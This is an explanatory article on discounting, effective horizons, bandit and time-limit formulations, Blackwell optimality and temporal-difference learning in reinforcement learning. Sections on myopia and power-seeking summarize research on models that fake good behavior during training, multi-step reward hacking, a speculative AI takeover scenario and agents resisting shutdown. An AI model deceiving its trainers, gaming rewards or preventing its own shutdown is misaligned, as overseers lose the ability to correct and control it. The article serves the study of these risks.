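# Discount factors, bandit formulations and horizon limits in reinforcement learning

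## Returns, horizons and the ways a learner is made short-sighted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Rewards often come late. A chess program, for example, wins only at the end of the game, and the decisive move may have come thirty moves earlier. Anyone who builds such a learner therefore has to decide how much a late reward counts relative to an early one, and most builders give more weight to the near future.

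*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard description at length. An agent (the program) interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a number, called the reward, and moves from its current state to a new one. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the agent chooses actions. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

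A small corridor illustrates all of these. It has five states in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and the agent starts in state 1. Stepping forward from any of states 1 to 4 gives no reward. Stepping forward from state 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the full walk takes five steps, with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. State 1 also has a side exit, which gives a reward of 0.1 immediately and ends the episode. The agent's only real decision is at the start, where it chooses between 0.1 now and 1 four steps later.

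The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step on, with later rewards usually weighted less. The weighting comes from the discount factor, gamma (γ), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Walking the corridor from the start therefore has a return of γ⁴, and taking the side exit has a return of 0.1 whatever γ is. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the immediate reward, and researchers call it myopic.

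A value function gives the return that an agent can expect. V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Because the return at one step equals the reward plus γ times the return at the next step, values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy it reads:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state ]

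In the corridor with γ = 0.9, state 5 is worth 1. State 4 gives no reward but leads to state 5, so it is worth 0.9. State 3 is then worth 0.81 and state 2 is worth 0.729. Walking on from state 1 is therefore worth 0.656, well above the 0.1 at the side exit, though a small enough γ reverses the order. Each step of this calculation uses only the value of the next state. The reward at the far end still affects the value of walking on from state 1 because each next state's value already includes it. Learning algorithms use the same fact.

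### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Discounting serves two purposes, as Murphy explains. It keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favors reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

Unless γ is zero, the weights never reach zero, so any single figure for the horizon is a convention. The most common is 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of all the weights, so a discounted infinite future has the same total weight as that many undiscounted steps. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls it the quasi-horizon. Murphy explains that discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, in which case its expected length is about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

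A stricter convention is to count steps until only a small share of the total weight remains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the ε-effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which that share is at most ε. Under ordinary discounting, the share left after h steps is γ^h, so the horizon is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. Setting ε to one half and skipping the rounding gives the half-life, ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which Hutter uses as the effective horizon. It is also the delay at which a single reward loses half its weight.

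| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life | Steps holding 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.76 | 6 |

The figures within a row differ widely. At γ = 0.99, an "effective horizon" can mean 69, 100 or 459 steps depending on the author, and a 100-step horizon leaves out about 37% of the weight (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Hutter describes an agent with γ = 0.95 as unable to plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead, which is roughly the range from the half-life to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.4, the half-life is shorter than one step because the immediate reward holds 60% of the weight.

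The ε-version has the advantage of a guarantee. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the return is scaled by (1 − γ) to lie in the same range. Leike proves that cutting off the value calculation at the ε-effective horizon then changes the value of any policy, in any environment, by at most ε. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the same bound to replace an infinite-horizon return, which no agent can finish collecting, with a finite-horizon one. In the ordinary unscaled return at γ = 0.99, however, an ε of 0.01 can mean an error of nearly one full unit of reward, if every step beyond the cutoff gives a reward of 1.

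The bound on rewards matters more, because a large enough distant reward can outweigh a nearer one even after discounting. With γ = 0.9, a reward 44 steps away keeps slightly under 1% of its weight, so a reward of 104 at that distance still beats a reward of 1 now. Reading "horizon of 10" as "indifferent to step 44" therefore assumes a limit on the size of the rewards.

Converting a horizon from steps to time also requires knowing how long a step lasts. In Murphy's example, a controller acts every tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. In a system that acts once a day, the same γ gives a horizon of about three weeks. Whether any of these horizons is long enough depends on the task. Hutter notes that five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but certainly not for chess; for every horizon, some task needs a longer one.

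### Four ways to shorten the horizon

Lowering γ is the mildest of the four standard devices, because it fades the future gradually and leaves the rest of the problem alone.

A contextual bandit formulation considers only immediate reward. The learner sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward, and the formulation assumes that the action has no effect on later contexts. Choosing which advertisement to show on a web page is the usual example. In state 1 of the corridor, a bandit learner compares immediate rewards of 0.1 and 0 and takes the side exit.

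A time limit ends every episode after a fixed number of steps. Rewards inside the limit can all count in full, and those beyond it count for nothing. In the corridor, for example, a limit of three steps means the agent never receives the final 1. Under a discount, the horizon stays the same length as the agent moves forward, whereas under a time limit it shrinks with every step. What the agent learns also depends heavily on whether the learning algorithm treats the cutoff as termination, a true end of the task, or as truncation, an interruption after which the task could have continued.

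Planners are programs that simulate possible futures before they act, and a lookahead limit sets how many steps they simulate. Chess programs have long worked this way, and they add a heuristic score for the position where the search stops. This score, the terminal value, stands in for all later rewards. Depending on its terminal value, a planner that simulates three steps down the corridor may find only zeros or may also get a good estimate of the 1 at the end.

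### Three things a horizon can belong to

People say that a system "has a horizon of ten steps" and may mean any of three things by it.

They may mean the stated objective, which is the formula the designers wrote down, such as a return with γ = 0.9 or total reward over a ten-step episode. This is the easiest horizon to know because one can read it off the code.

A learner's horizon can mean the horizon of its update, the calculation that changes the policy or the value function. This horizon covers the consequences that can influence the change. Joe Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, separates two notions of an episode on this basis. The "intuitive episode" is whatever natural-seeming unit the designers chose to call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the span over which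 training directly pressures the model to optimize. If a training run lasts from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can be at most six months long, because no update in that run could have responded to anything later. It may be far shorter, and it may not match the intuitive episode.

Or they may mean the behavior of the trained policy, specifically whether it gives up reward now in a way that raises reward later. Carlsmith's example is a model that trainers reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model could learn to pursue coins within ten minutes, or to pursue as many coins as possible over all time, which may earn just as much during training. Nothing after minute ten affects the updates, so they do nothing to remove the longer goal. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who plan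 for the next trillion.

The three horizons can differ in either direction. Selection can lengthen the horizon that matters for training. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, and learn from each game separately. The trainers then keep whichever agent does best in the last game. Each update depends on only one game, but the selection step, an outer loop, favors any agent that sacrificed early games to play the last one better. Carlsmith expects such pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from the updates in many cases. That seems right for this example, because the trainers choose among the 1,000 agents only once, while each agent receives hundreds of updates. Even without an outer loop, some one-step learners give up reward for the sake of a later episode.

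A supervisor with foresight can produce the same effect openly. Suppose someone who knows where the corridor leads gives the agent a reward of 0.5 for its first step forward. A learner with γ = 0 now walks past the side exit. It maximizes only its immediate reward, but its behavior leads toward a reward four steps away because the supervisor based the immediate reward on a forecast.

### Why some safety researchers want short horizons

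Most reasons for shortening a horizon are practical, such as keeping sums finite and search trees small. Some AI safety researchers have a different reason, which is that an agent that gains nothing from later reward has no incentive to invest in changing the future by acquiring resources, winning trust it means to abuse, or altering the people and systems that will later judge it.

The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* considers myopia as a safeguard against deception, where a model behaves well in training only so that its developers will deploy it with its real goals intact. Such a model gives up something now for a later benefit, which a fully myopic agent should never do. The essay illustrates this with a button that gives the agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic reward-maximizer presses it. An agent that holds back is trading present reward for future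 reward, and researchers hope to rule out that willingness. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an extreme far-sighted case, which it labels speculative, in which a model that seeks reward over calendar time might help a future AI takeover because it expects the AIs that win to reward it afterwards.

*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", turns the idea into a training method. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent spends several actions setting up a way to collect reward that its designers never meant to give. Ordinary training strengthens the preparatory actions because they lead to high reward later. *MONA* credits each action only with its own reward, so later reward doesn't strengthen the actions that prepared for it. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, each action's reward includes an overseer's judgment of whether the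 action looks good for the long run, much like the 0.5 in the corridor. The overseer judges without waiting for the outcome, since feedback from real outcomes could bring the hacking back.

The safety argument requires a short horizon in the agent's behavior, but designers can directly set one only in the objective and the update. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient. Even an agent that counts only present reward may not press the button. If it believes that its predecessors reason exactly as it does, then pressing implies that the last one pressed too, for a total of −9, while not pressing implies a total of 0. The agent may also hold back if the penalty falls on every step after the thousandth and it does not know which step it is on. If it thinks the chance of being past that point is more than 10%, the expected penalty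 for pressing exceeds the gain of 1. Both cases require an agent that reasons about copies of itself or about its own place in time, which a very capable system might do but a simple corridor learner does not.

The essay's most direct counterexample does not depend on such reasoning. An agent whose goal is "do not press the button" could pursue it one step at a time and would be perfectly myopic.

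## What the choice of discount factor makes optimal

A reward of R that arrives k steps from now is worth γ^k·R now, so it is worth more than an immediate reward of 1 when R exceeds 1/γ^k. At γ = 0.5 and a delay of ten steps, R must exceed 1,024.

| γ | Reward needed after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 2.87 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | about 10^15 |

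The required size grows exponentially with the delay, but for any γ above zero it is always finite.

When an agent chooses between two future rewards, the only delay that affects the choice is the gap between them, because the steps before the earlier reward discount both equally. For example, an agent with γ = 0.6 has a horizon of 2.5 steps by the usual formula, 1/(1 − γ). Offered 0.1 at step 100 or 1 at step 104, it still chooses the later reward, because the four extra steps reduce the 1 to 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13, which is more than 0.1.

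In the corridor, the side exit's return of 0.1 equals the walk's discounted return of γ⁴ at γ ≈ 0.56. The agent takes the exit if γ is lower than that and walks if it is higher.

If we replace the exit with the option of standing still for no reward, walking is worth γ⁴ and standing still forever is worth 0, so the agent walks at every γ above 0. Even at γ = 0.01, where its horizon is about one step, the walk is worth 0.00000001, still more than zero. The agent also walks without pausing, because each wasted step multiplies the final reward by γ again.

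Discounting therefore keeps an agent from pursuing a distant reward only by making that reward worth less than a nearer one, such as the exit, or less than the penalties for pursuing it. If each step down the corridor carries a penalty of 0.01, for instance, the agent stays put whenever γ is below about 0.35. Without a nearer reward or penalty, an optimal agent pursues the distant reward at any γ above zero. A designer who uses a low γ to keep an agent out of long projects is also relying on those nearer rewards and penalties.

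When γ is exactly 0, only the immediate reward counts. In the corridor without the exit, walking and standing still then tie in states 1 to 4, so an optimal agent may do either. This tie does little to restrain the agent, because walking to the far end is still one of the optimal policies.

### How much the rest of the future can add up to

The threshold rule covers a single delayed reward, but a long stream of rewards adds up. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, everything from a delay of H steps onward is worth at most

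γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … = γ^H / (1 − γ)

If one action leads another by more than this amount over the first H steps, later rewards cannot change which action is better. Suppose the corridor leads to an endless stream of rewards of 1. With γ = 0.5, the stream is worth 0.125 if it starts four steps away, and the agent should walk to it. If it starts five steps away, it is worth 0.0625, and the agent should take the side exit. With γ = 0.9, the stream is worth more than the exit even if it starts as far as 43 steps away.

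Like Leike's bound, this one holds only if rewards are capped. Without a cap, only γ = 0 guarantees that the agent ignores rewards at step 50, or even at step 5,000.

### Why a real learner may be more short-sighted

An agent that calculates values exactly will act on a value as small as 0.00000001. A learner estimates values from experience, and its errors may be far larger than that. Whether it still chooses the best action depends on how these errors compare with the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. At the start of the corridor without the exit, the second-best choice is to stand still for one step and then walk, so the gap is γ⁴ − γ⁵. This is 0.066 at γ = 0.9 and 0.00009 at γ = 0.1. An estimation error of 0.001 is harmless in the first case but can easily reverse the choice in the second.

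Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far small gaps explain the failures of learners with a low γ. In their task, a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end, always moving left was optimal at every γ. Learners that kept a separate table entry for each state performed well at every γ. When learners instead used features shared by two, three or five neighboring states, performance dropped sharply below some threshold γ, and wider sharing raised the threshold. The features could represent the correct values exactly, so the drop came from the learning process.

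Van Seijen and colleagues propose that the trouble at low γ comes from gaps of very different sizes in different states. Small gaps alone don't explain it, because multiplying all rewards by 100 made every gap 100 times larger but barely changed performance. In the corridor, the gap in state 5 is 10,000 times the gap in state 1 at γ = 0.1, but only 1.5 times at γ = 0.9. A learner with shared features may make errors of similar size in every state, so an error that is harmless near the goal can exceed the gap far from it. In support of this, a version of the learner that used the logarithms of values, which makes the gaps more even, succeeded on the chain at low γ too.

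A low γ can thus make a trained agent ignore distant reward that an optimal agent would pursue. However, this extra short-sightedness comes from imprecise learning. It would be unwise to rely on it for safety, because a better algorithm can remove it, as the logarithmic version shows.

### Preferences can switch more than once

In the corridor, raising γ changes the best choice only once. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe two forks, one of which behaves the same way. In their "trap-jackpot" fork, going left gives 10 immediately and going right gives 200 four steps later. The agent switches to the right at γ ≈ 0.47. (The paper puts the switch at 0.5, but by its own figures the right branch is already ahead there, at 12.5 to 10.)

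In the "hazard" fork, the optimal choice changes twice as γ increases. Going left gives 10 immediately, while going right gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. At γ = 0.2 the agent goes left because the reward of 50 is discounted too heavily. At γ = 0.5 it goes right because the 50 counts for enough, and the penalty one step later counts for only half as much. At γ = 0.9 it goes left again because the penalty nearly cancels the reward.

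In this fork, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 turns an agent that avoids the penalty into one that incurs it. Discounting shrinks delayed harm just as it shrinks delayed reward, so shortening the horizon as a precaution doesn't always make an agent more cautious.

A higher γ does not always give a better result by the designer's own measure. Van Seijen and colleagues computed the best policy for each γ on several small tasks and scored it by its total undiscounted reward over 12 steps. In one task, where a small penalty came before a large reward, high values of γ did best. In another, a low γ did better because its policy collected a small reward on the way to a large one, while the policy for a high γ went for the large reward first and ran out of time for the small one. In a third, where wind could blow the agent into a penalty and a long detour reduced the risk, an intermediate γ did best.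 These effects are separate from the use of a low γ as a regularizer to limit overfitting when data are scarce.

There is no general limit on the number of switches. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that, for any even number of chosen switching points, one can build a problem in which the optimal policy switches between two candidates at those points. In the construction, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other starts a chain of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, whose discounted sum r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + … is a polynomial in γ. One can choose the rewards so that this polynomial crosses 1 at each switching point.

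Within any one finite problem, though, the optimal policy switches only finitely many times as γ varies. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) credits this result to Smallwood in 1966. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many fixed policies to compare. The value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of any two policies either coincide everywhere or cross only finitely often.

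### How close to 1 is close enough

Because the optimal policy switches only finitely many times as γ rises toward 1, some policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has one. It also maximizes the long-run average reward per step. A policy that maximizes this average may not be Blackwell optimal, because rewards collected in any finite stretch don't affect an average over infinitely many steps.

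Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It is about 0.56 in the corridor and about 0.72 in the hazard fork. It can be higher than the point from which a Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. In one of their examples, the first action is worth 1, the second 6γ − 8γ², and the third (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is optimal up to γ = 1/4, the second is better between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is optimal again from 1/2 onward. The third action ties with the first at exactly γ = 3/4, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4. A program that solves the problem at that value might return the third action, which is not optimal at any higher γ.

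Above this point, changing γ has no effect on what is optimal. In the corridor, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.6 shortens the horizon from 100 steps to 2.5 but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Whether a given γ restrains an agent depends on how it compares with the task's thresholds, which do not appear in the horizon formula. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the Blackwell discount factor is always below 1 for language models that solve reasoning problems of limited length.

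The threshold can be extremely close to 1, though, even in small problems. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that can be illustrated with seven states and simple numbers. In the starting state, an agent can either wait, with a reward of 0, or accept a reward of −1 for a one-in-ten chance of moving on. Five more moves follow, each of which succeeds one time in ten and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. The last state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching this stream of rewards, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), so trying makes sense only if γ is above roughly 0.999999. According to earlier results reviewed in the paper, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold can grow like 2^(n/3) in problems with n states and random transitions.

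With infinitely many states, the optimal policy may keep changing as γ approaches 1. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an environment in which the agent can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 after waiting one step, 3/4 after waiting two, and so on. With γ = 0.9 it should wait two steps. With γ = 0.99 it should wait eight or nine, and the best wait keeps growing as γ gets closer to 1. Hutter uses a similar problem to show that an agent that maximizes total reward over an ever longer lifetime keeps postponing and ends up with nothing.

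### Power-seeking at low and high discount factors

The safety argument for a short horizon is that the agent gains too little from acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown to make either worthwhile. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves several theorems about when optimal agents do these things, and the results depend on the discount factor γ.

A state's power can be measured by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and leaving out the state's own reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state, where the agent can only remain, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state for good has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Both figures are the same at every γ between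 0 and 1, so even an agent that cares about little beyond the next step is better off with two choices for that step than with one.

One group of theorems holds for every γ from 0 to 1. Suppose the options after one action include an exact copy of the options after another, and a further condition limits how the two sets of states connect. Then, across all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the exact symmetry this requires.

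When γ is near 0, differences in the next reward easily outweigh the advantage of having more options. If rewards are independent random draws, the two actions become equally likely to be optimal as γ approaches 0, because the choice comes to depend only on the reward of the next state. Having more options still matters when the next rewards tie. Suppose two doors lead to equally rewarding rooms, one with a single exit and the other with two, and each exit leads to a final state with a random reward. An agent with γ = 0.1 chooses the room with two exits two times out of three, because that is how often the best of the three final states lies behind it. Low-γ agents can therefore still seek power over the next few steps. Turner and colleagues use "γ = 0" to mean the limit as γ falls toward 0, where later rewards still break ties. An agent with γ exactly 0 would be indifferent between the rooms.

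The theorems about shutdown apply to a wider range of environments, but they concern agents that maximize average reward, the case γ = 1. Average reward depends only on where the agent ends up. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final situations within reach. If the rewards are shuffled, the game-over state is rarely the best place to end up, so for most reward functions such an agent avoids dying. The same argument applies to being switched off.

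Part of this carries over to high discount factors. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly increases it at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper's claim that optimal agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others is only a conjecture. These theorems all concern optimal policies in finite environments, and they count every shuffled reward function equally, whereas designers choose theirs deliberately. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many non-optimal decision procedures.

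The discounting formulas can be used to estimate how strong the incentive is at a particular γ. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, its operators will switch it off ten steps from now, and it can prevent this by giving up some reward now. Preventing the shutdown adds γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) to its discounted return, which is 3.5 at γ = 0.9 and 0.002 at γ = 0.5. If the agent must give up 0.1, it will prevent the shutdown at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.5. If it doesn't have to give up any reward, it will prevent the shutdown at either value.

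### The length of a time step

A discount factor applies per step, so a designer who changes the step length must also change γ to keep the same weighting in real time. The new γ is the old γ raised to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. For example, 0.9 per second becomes about 0.99 per tenth of a second. If the designer leaves γ at 0.9 and lets the agent act ten times as often, the weight of a reward one second away falls from 0.9 to about 0.35.

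Changing the length of a time step while keeping γ fixed can change which policy is optimal. If the four steps of delay in the corridor become 40 shorter ones, the threshold for walking past the exit rises from 0.56 to 0.94, and an agent with γ = 0.9 switches to the exit, although the task differs only in how often the agent acts. The γ that matches a given interest rate also depends on step length. Dewanto and Gallagher note that (1 − γ)/γ can stand for an interest rate. A rate of 5% a year means a γ of 0.952 for yearly steps but 0.99987 for daily ones.

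Engineers can't always choose the step length freely. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated engine in which detonation waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. The overall wave pattern can take about 25 rotations to change substantially. If the controller acts once per rotation, the result arrives about 25 steps later, and with γ = 0.99 a reward for the new pattern keeps 78% of its weight. If it acts ten times per rotation, the delay is 250 steps and the reward keeps only 8%. Holme and colleagues described the engine in a frame of reference that moves with the waves, which let the controller act more slowly while still controlling individual waves. It also learned more reliably.

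### Discounts that make an agent change its plans

All the examples so far use exponential, or geometric, discounting. Its major advantage is that the agent sticks to its plans. If the agent prefers one future reward to another today, it will have the same preference tomorrow, because each passing day multiplies both values by the same number.

Other discounts lack this property. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward after t steps the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant, and many behavioral scientists think it describes people better. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather take the $100 immediately than wait another day for the $110. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 also switches. It values the $110 at $3.44 and the $100 at $3.23 at first, but at $55 and $100 after 30 days.

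*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which a hyperbolic discounter abandons its own plan. The agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30), and it can go home for 0 at either of the first two steps. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. Exercising is then worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home without using the membership. An exponential discounter never makes this mistake. It buys the membership and exercises if γ is above about 0.59, and never buys if γ is lower.

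If the weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind with this consistency, a result that both papers trace to 1955 work by the economist Robert Strotz. Even a planner that always looks exactly two steps ahead can postpone a reward forever. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) shows that inconsistency can also arise when γ varies over time.

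Lattimore and Hutter extend Strotz's result to agents whose discounting may change with age. Such an agent is consistent if and only if its weights on the remaining steps keep the same proportions at every age. A fixed end date meets this condition because, at every age, steps before the end count fully and steps after it count for nothing. Hutter's scheme of weighting step k by 1/k², with k counted from the start of the agent's life, also meets it. An agent with this discount becomes more far-sighted as it ages but never reverses a plan. Lattimore and Hutter also show that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in γ, cause only small losses.

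An agent that knows it will change its mind has a reason to bind its future self. At the start of the gym example, a hyperbolic discounter that foresaw its later choice would give up as much as 1 unit of reward for a contract that forced it to exercise. A designer who wants an agent that doesn't try to control its own future therefore has reason to avoid such discounts, even if they look short-sighted.

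Consistency also makes learning easier. Under exponential discounting, an agent will rank the remaining plans at the next step just as it does now, so a learner can reuse the next state's value, as in the Bellman equation.

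## How bootstrapped values carry distant reward into one-step updates

A learner can reuse the next state's value before it knows what that value is. Temporal-difference (TD) learning starts from arbitrary guesses, often all zero. After each step, it moves its guess for the state it has just left toward a target: the reward it received plus the discounted guess for the state it reached. Because the target contains another guess, researchers call this bootstrapping. The simplest version, TD(0), is

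V(s) ← V(s) + α·[ r + γ·V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and its value counts as 0 if the episode has ended. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the guess moves. At α = 1, the new guess equals the target. The quantity in brackets is the TD error.

Q-learning applies the same idea to action values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·(the maximum over a′ of Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a) ]

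TD(0) estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning takes a maximum over actions, so it estimates the value of the best policy even while the agent explores. Each update uses only one observed reward.

### Tracing one reward back through the corridor

The corridor now has no side exit, with γ = 0.5, α = 1 and all values starting at zero. The agent walks from state 1 to the end several times and updates each state's value as it leaves that state.

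| After walk | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

On the first walk, only the last step brings any reward, so only state 5 gains value. On the second walk, the agent gets no reward for leaving state 4 but arrives in state 5, which is now worth 1, so state 4 becomes worth 0.5. Each further walk carries the value back by one state. After five walks, every value is correct and further walks change nothing.

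With γ = 0, the target is just the immediate reward. State 5 still reaches 1 on the first walk, but the other four states stay at zero no matter how long training lasts.

The two learners run the same code on the same experience and use one reward per update, but only one is myopic. A learner can therefore pursue a long-term objective with one-step updates. γ sets how much a distant reward counts, while the number of observed rewards per update affects how quickly that reward's influence spreads. The name TD(0) can be misleading because the 0 is the value of λ, a separate parameter, not γ.

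The slow spread can make a far-sighted learner look myopic for a while. With the side exit restored and γ = 0.9, a Q-learner that has tried the exit once values it at 0.1. It values stepping forward from state 1 at 0 through its first four full walks, then at 0.656 after the fifth. If we tested the agent after four walks, it would take the exit, but after five it would walk past. With α = 0.1, the fifth walk raises the value of stepping forward to only about 0.000007, so the change takes much longer. More training removes this kind of short-sightedness.

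By the fifth walk, the update in state 1 depends on a reward the agent collected on an earlier walk and stored in the values of later states. The same can happen across the boundary between two episodes if the code bootstraps there.

### How much to observe and how much to estimate

A learner can also wait for several rewards before it bootstraps. The n-step return adds up n observed rewards and uses a value estimate for everything after them:

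r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γ^(n−1)·r(t+n−1) + γ^n·V(s(t+n))

With n = 2, the final reward reaches state 1 of the corridor on the third walk instead of the fifth. With n = 5, it arrives on the first walk, and the learner no longer needs any estimates. These learners all end up with the same values because they use the same γ. Raising n speeds up learning in the corridor without lengthening the horizon of the objective.

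The λ-return blends all the n-step returns. Its definition is recursive:

G^λ(t) = r(t) + γ·[ (1 − λ)·V(s(t+1)) + λ·G^λ(t+1) ]

At each future step, a fraction 1 − λ of the remaining return comes from the value estimate, and the rest comes from further observation. Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0), and λ = 1 gives the fully observed (Monte Carlo) return. If the values are correct, a reward k steps away has total weight γ^k, and a share λ^k of that weight comes from direct observation. At λ = 0.95, about 36% of the weight of a reward 20 steps away comes from direct observation and the other 64% comes from value estimates.

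If the value estimates were always zero, the estimated part would vanish and the reward would keep only the weight (γλ)^k, so λ would act as an extra discount. With good value estimates, λ doesn't shorten the horizon. To work out the horizon from a training configuration, one therefore needs to know whether the learner has a value function, as well as γ and λ.

An error in one state's estimated value passes into the targets of the states before it. If every update overshoots its target by 0.01, the estimate for state 5 is too high by 0.01, the estimate for state 4 by 0.01 + γ·0.01, and so on. In a long corridor, the error approaches 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.02 at γ = 0.5 but 1 at γ = 0.99, as large as the reward at the end. Bootstrapping only every tenth step at γ = 0.99 reduces the error to about 0.1.

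Q-learning also tends to overestimate values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the larger of the two averages 0.05.

Longer observed returns avoid much of this, but they vary more between episodes because they include the random events of many steps. The usual advice is to choose n or λ to balance this noise against the errors in estimates.

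An error can also be systematic. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, analyzed an agent that observes and controls one quantity while a second, hidden quantity keeps disturbing it. The best policy that uses only the current observation has a control cost 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's, but a standard learner with a one-step bootstrapped critic moves toward a policy whose control cost is 35% higher than that of this best policy. The critic attributes the hidden quantity's effects to the observed one, and at the best policy it estimates the curvature of the value function as 16.7, when the true figure is 1.11. Using more observed reward before bootstrapping corrects the problem, but giving the agent a memory of past observations did not help in Gözel's experiments.

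### Values that stop at a fixed horizon

If bootstrapping is what carries distant reward back, a designer can limit how far it carries it. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, do this by learning a separate value function for each horizon h from 1 up to a chosen limit H. The value V^h(s) estimates the total reward over the next h steps only, and its update is

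V^h(s) ← V^h(s) + α·[ r + γ·V^(h−1)(s′) − V^h(s) ], with V^0 = 0 in every state

One step has passed when the agent reaches s′, so the target uses the value of s′ over a horizon one step shorter. The chain of targets ends at V^0, which is zero by definition.

In the corridor with γ = 1, the one-step values of states 1 to 5 are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The two-step values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the three-step values are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. More training never raises the three-step values of states 1 and 2. An agent that acts on three-step values takes the side exit, while one that acts on five-step values continues past it.

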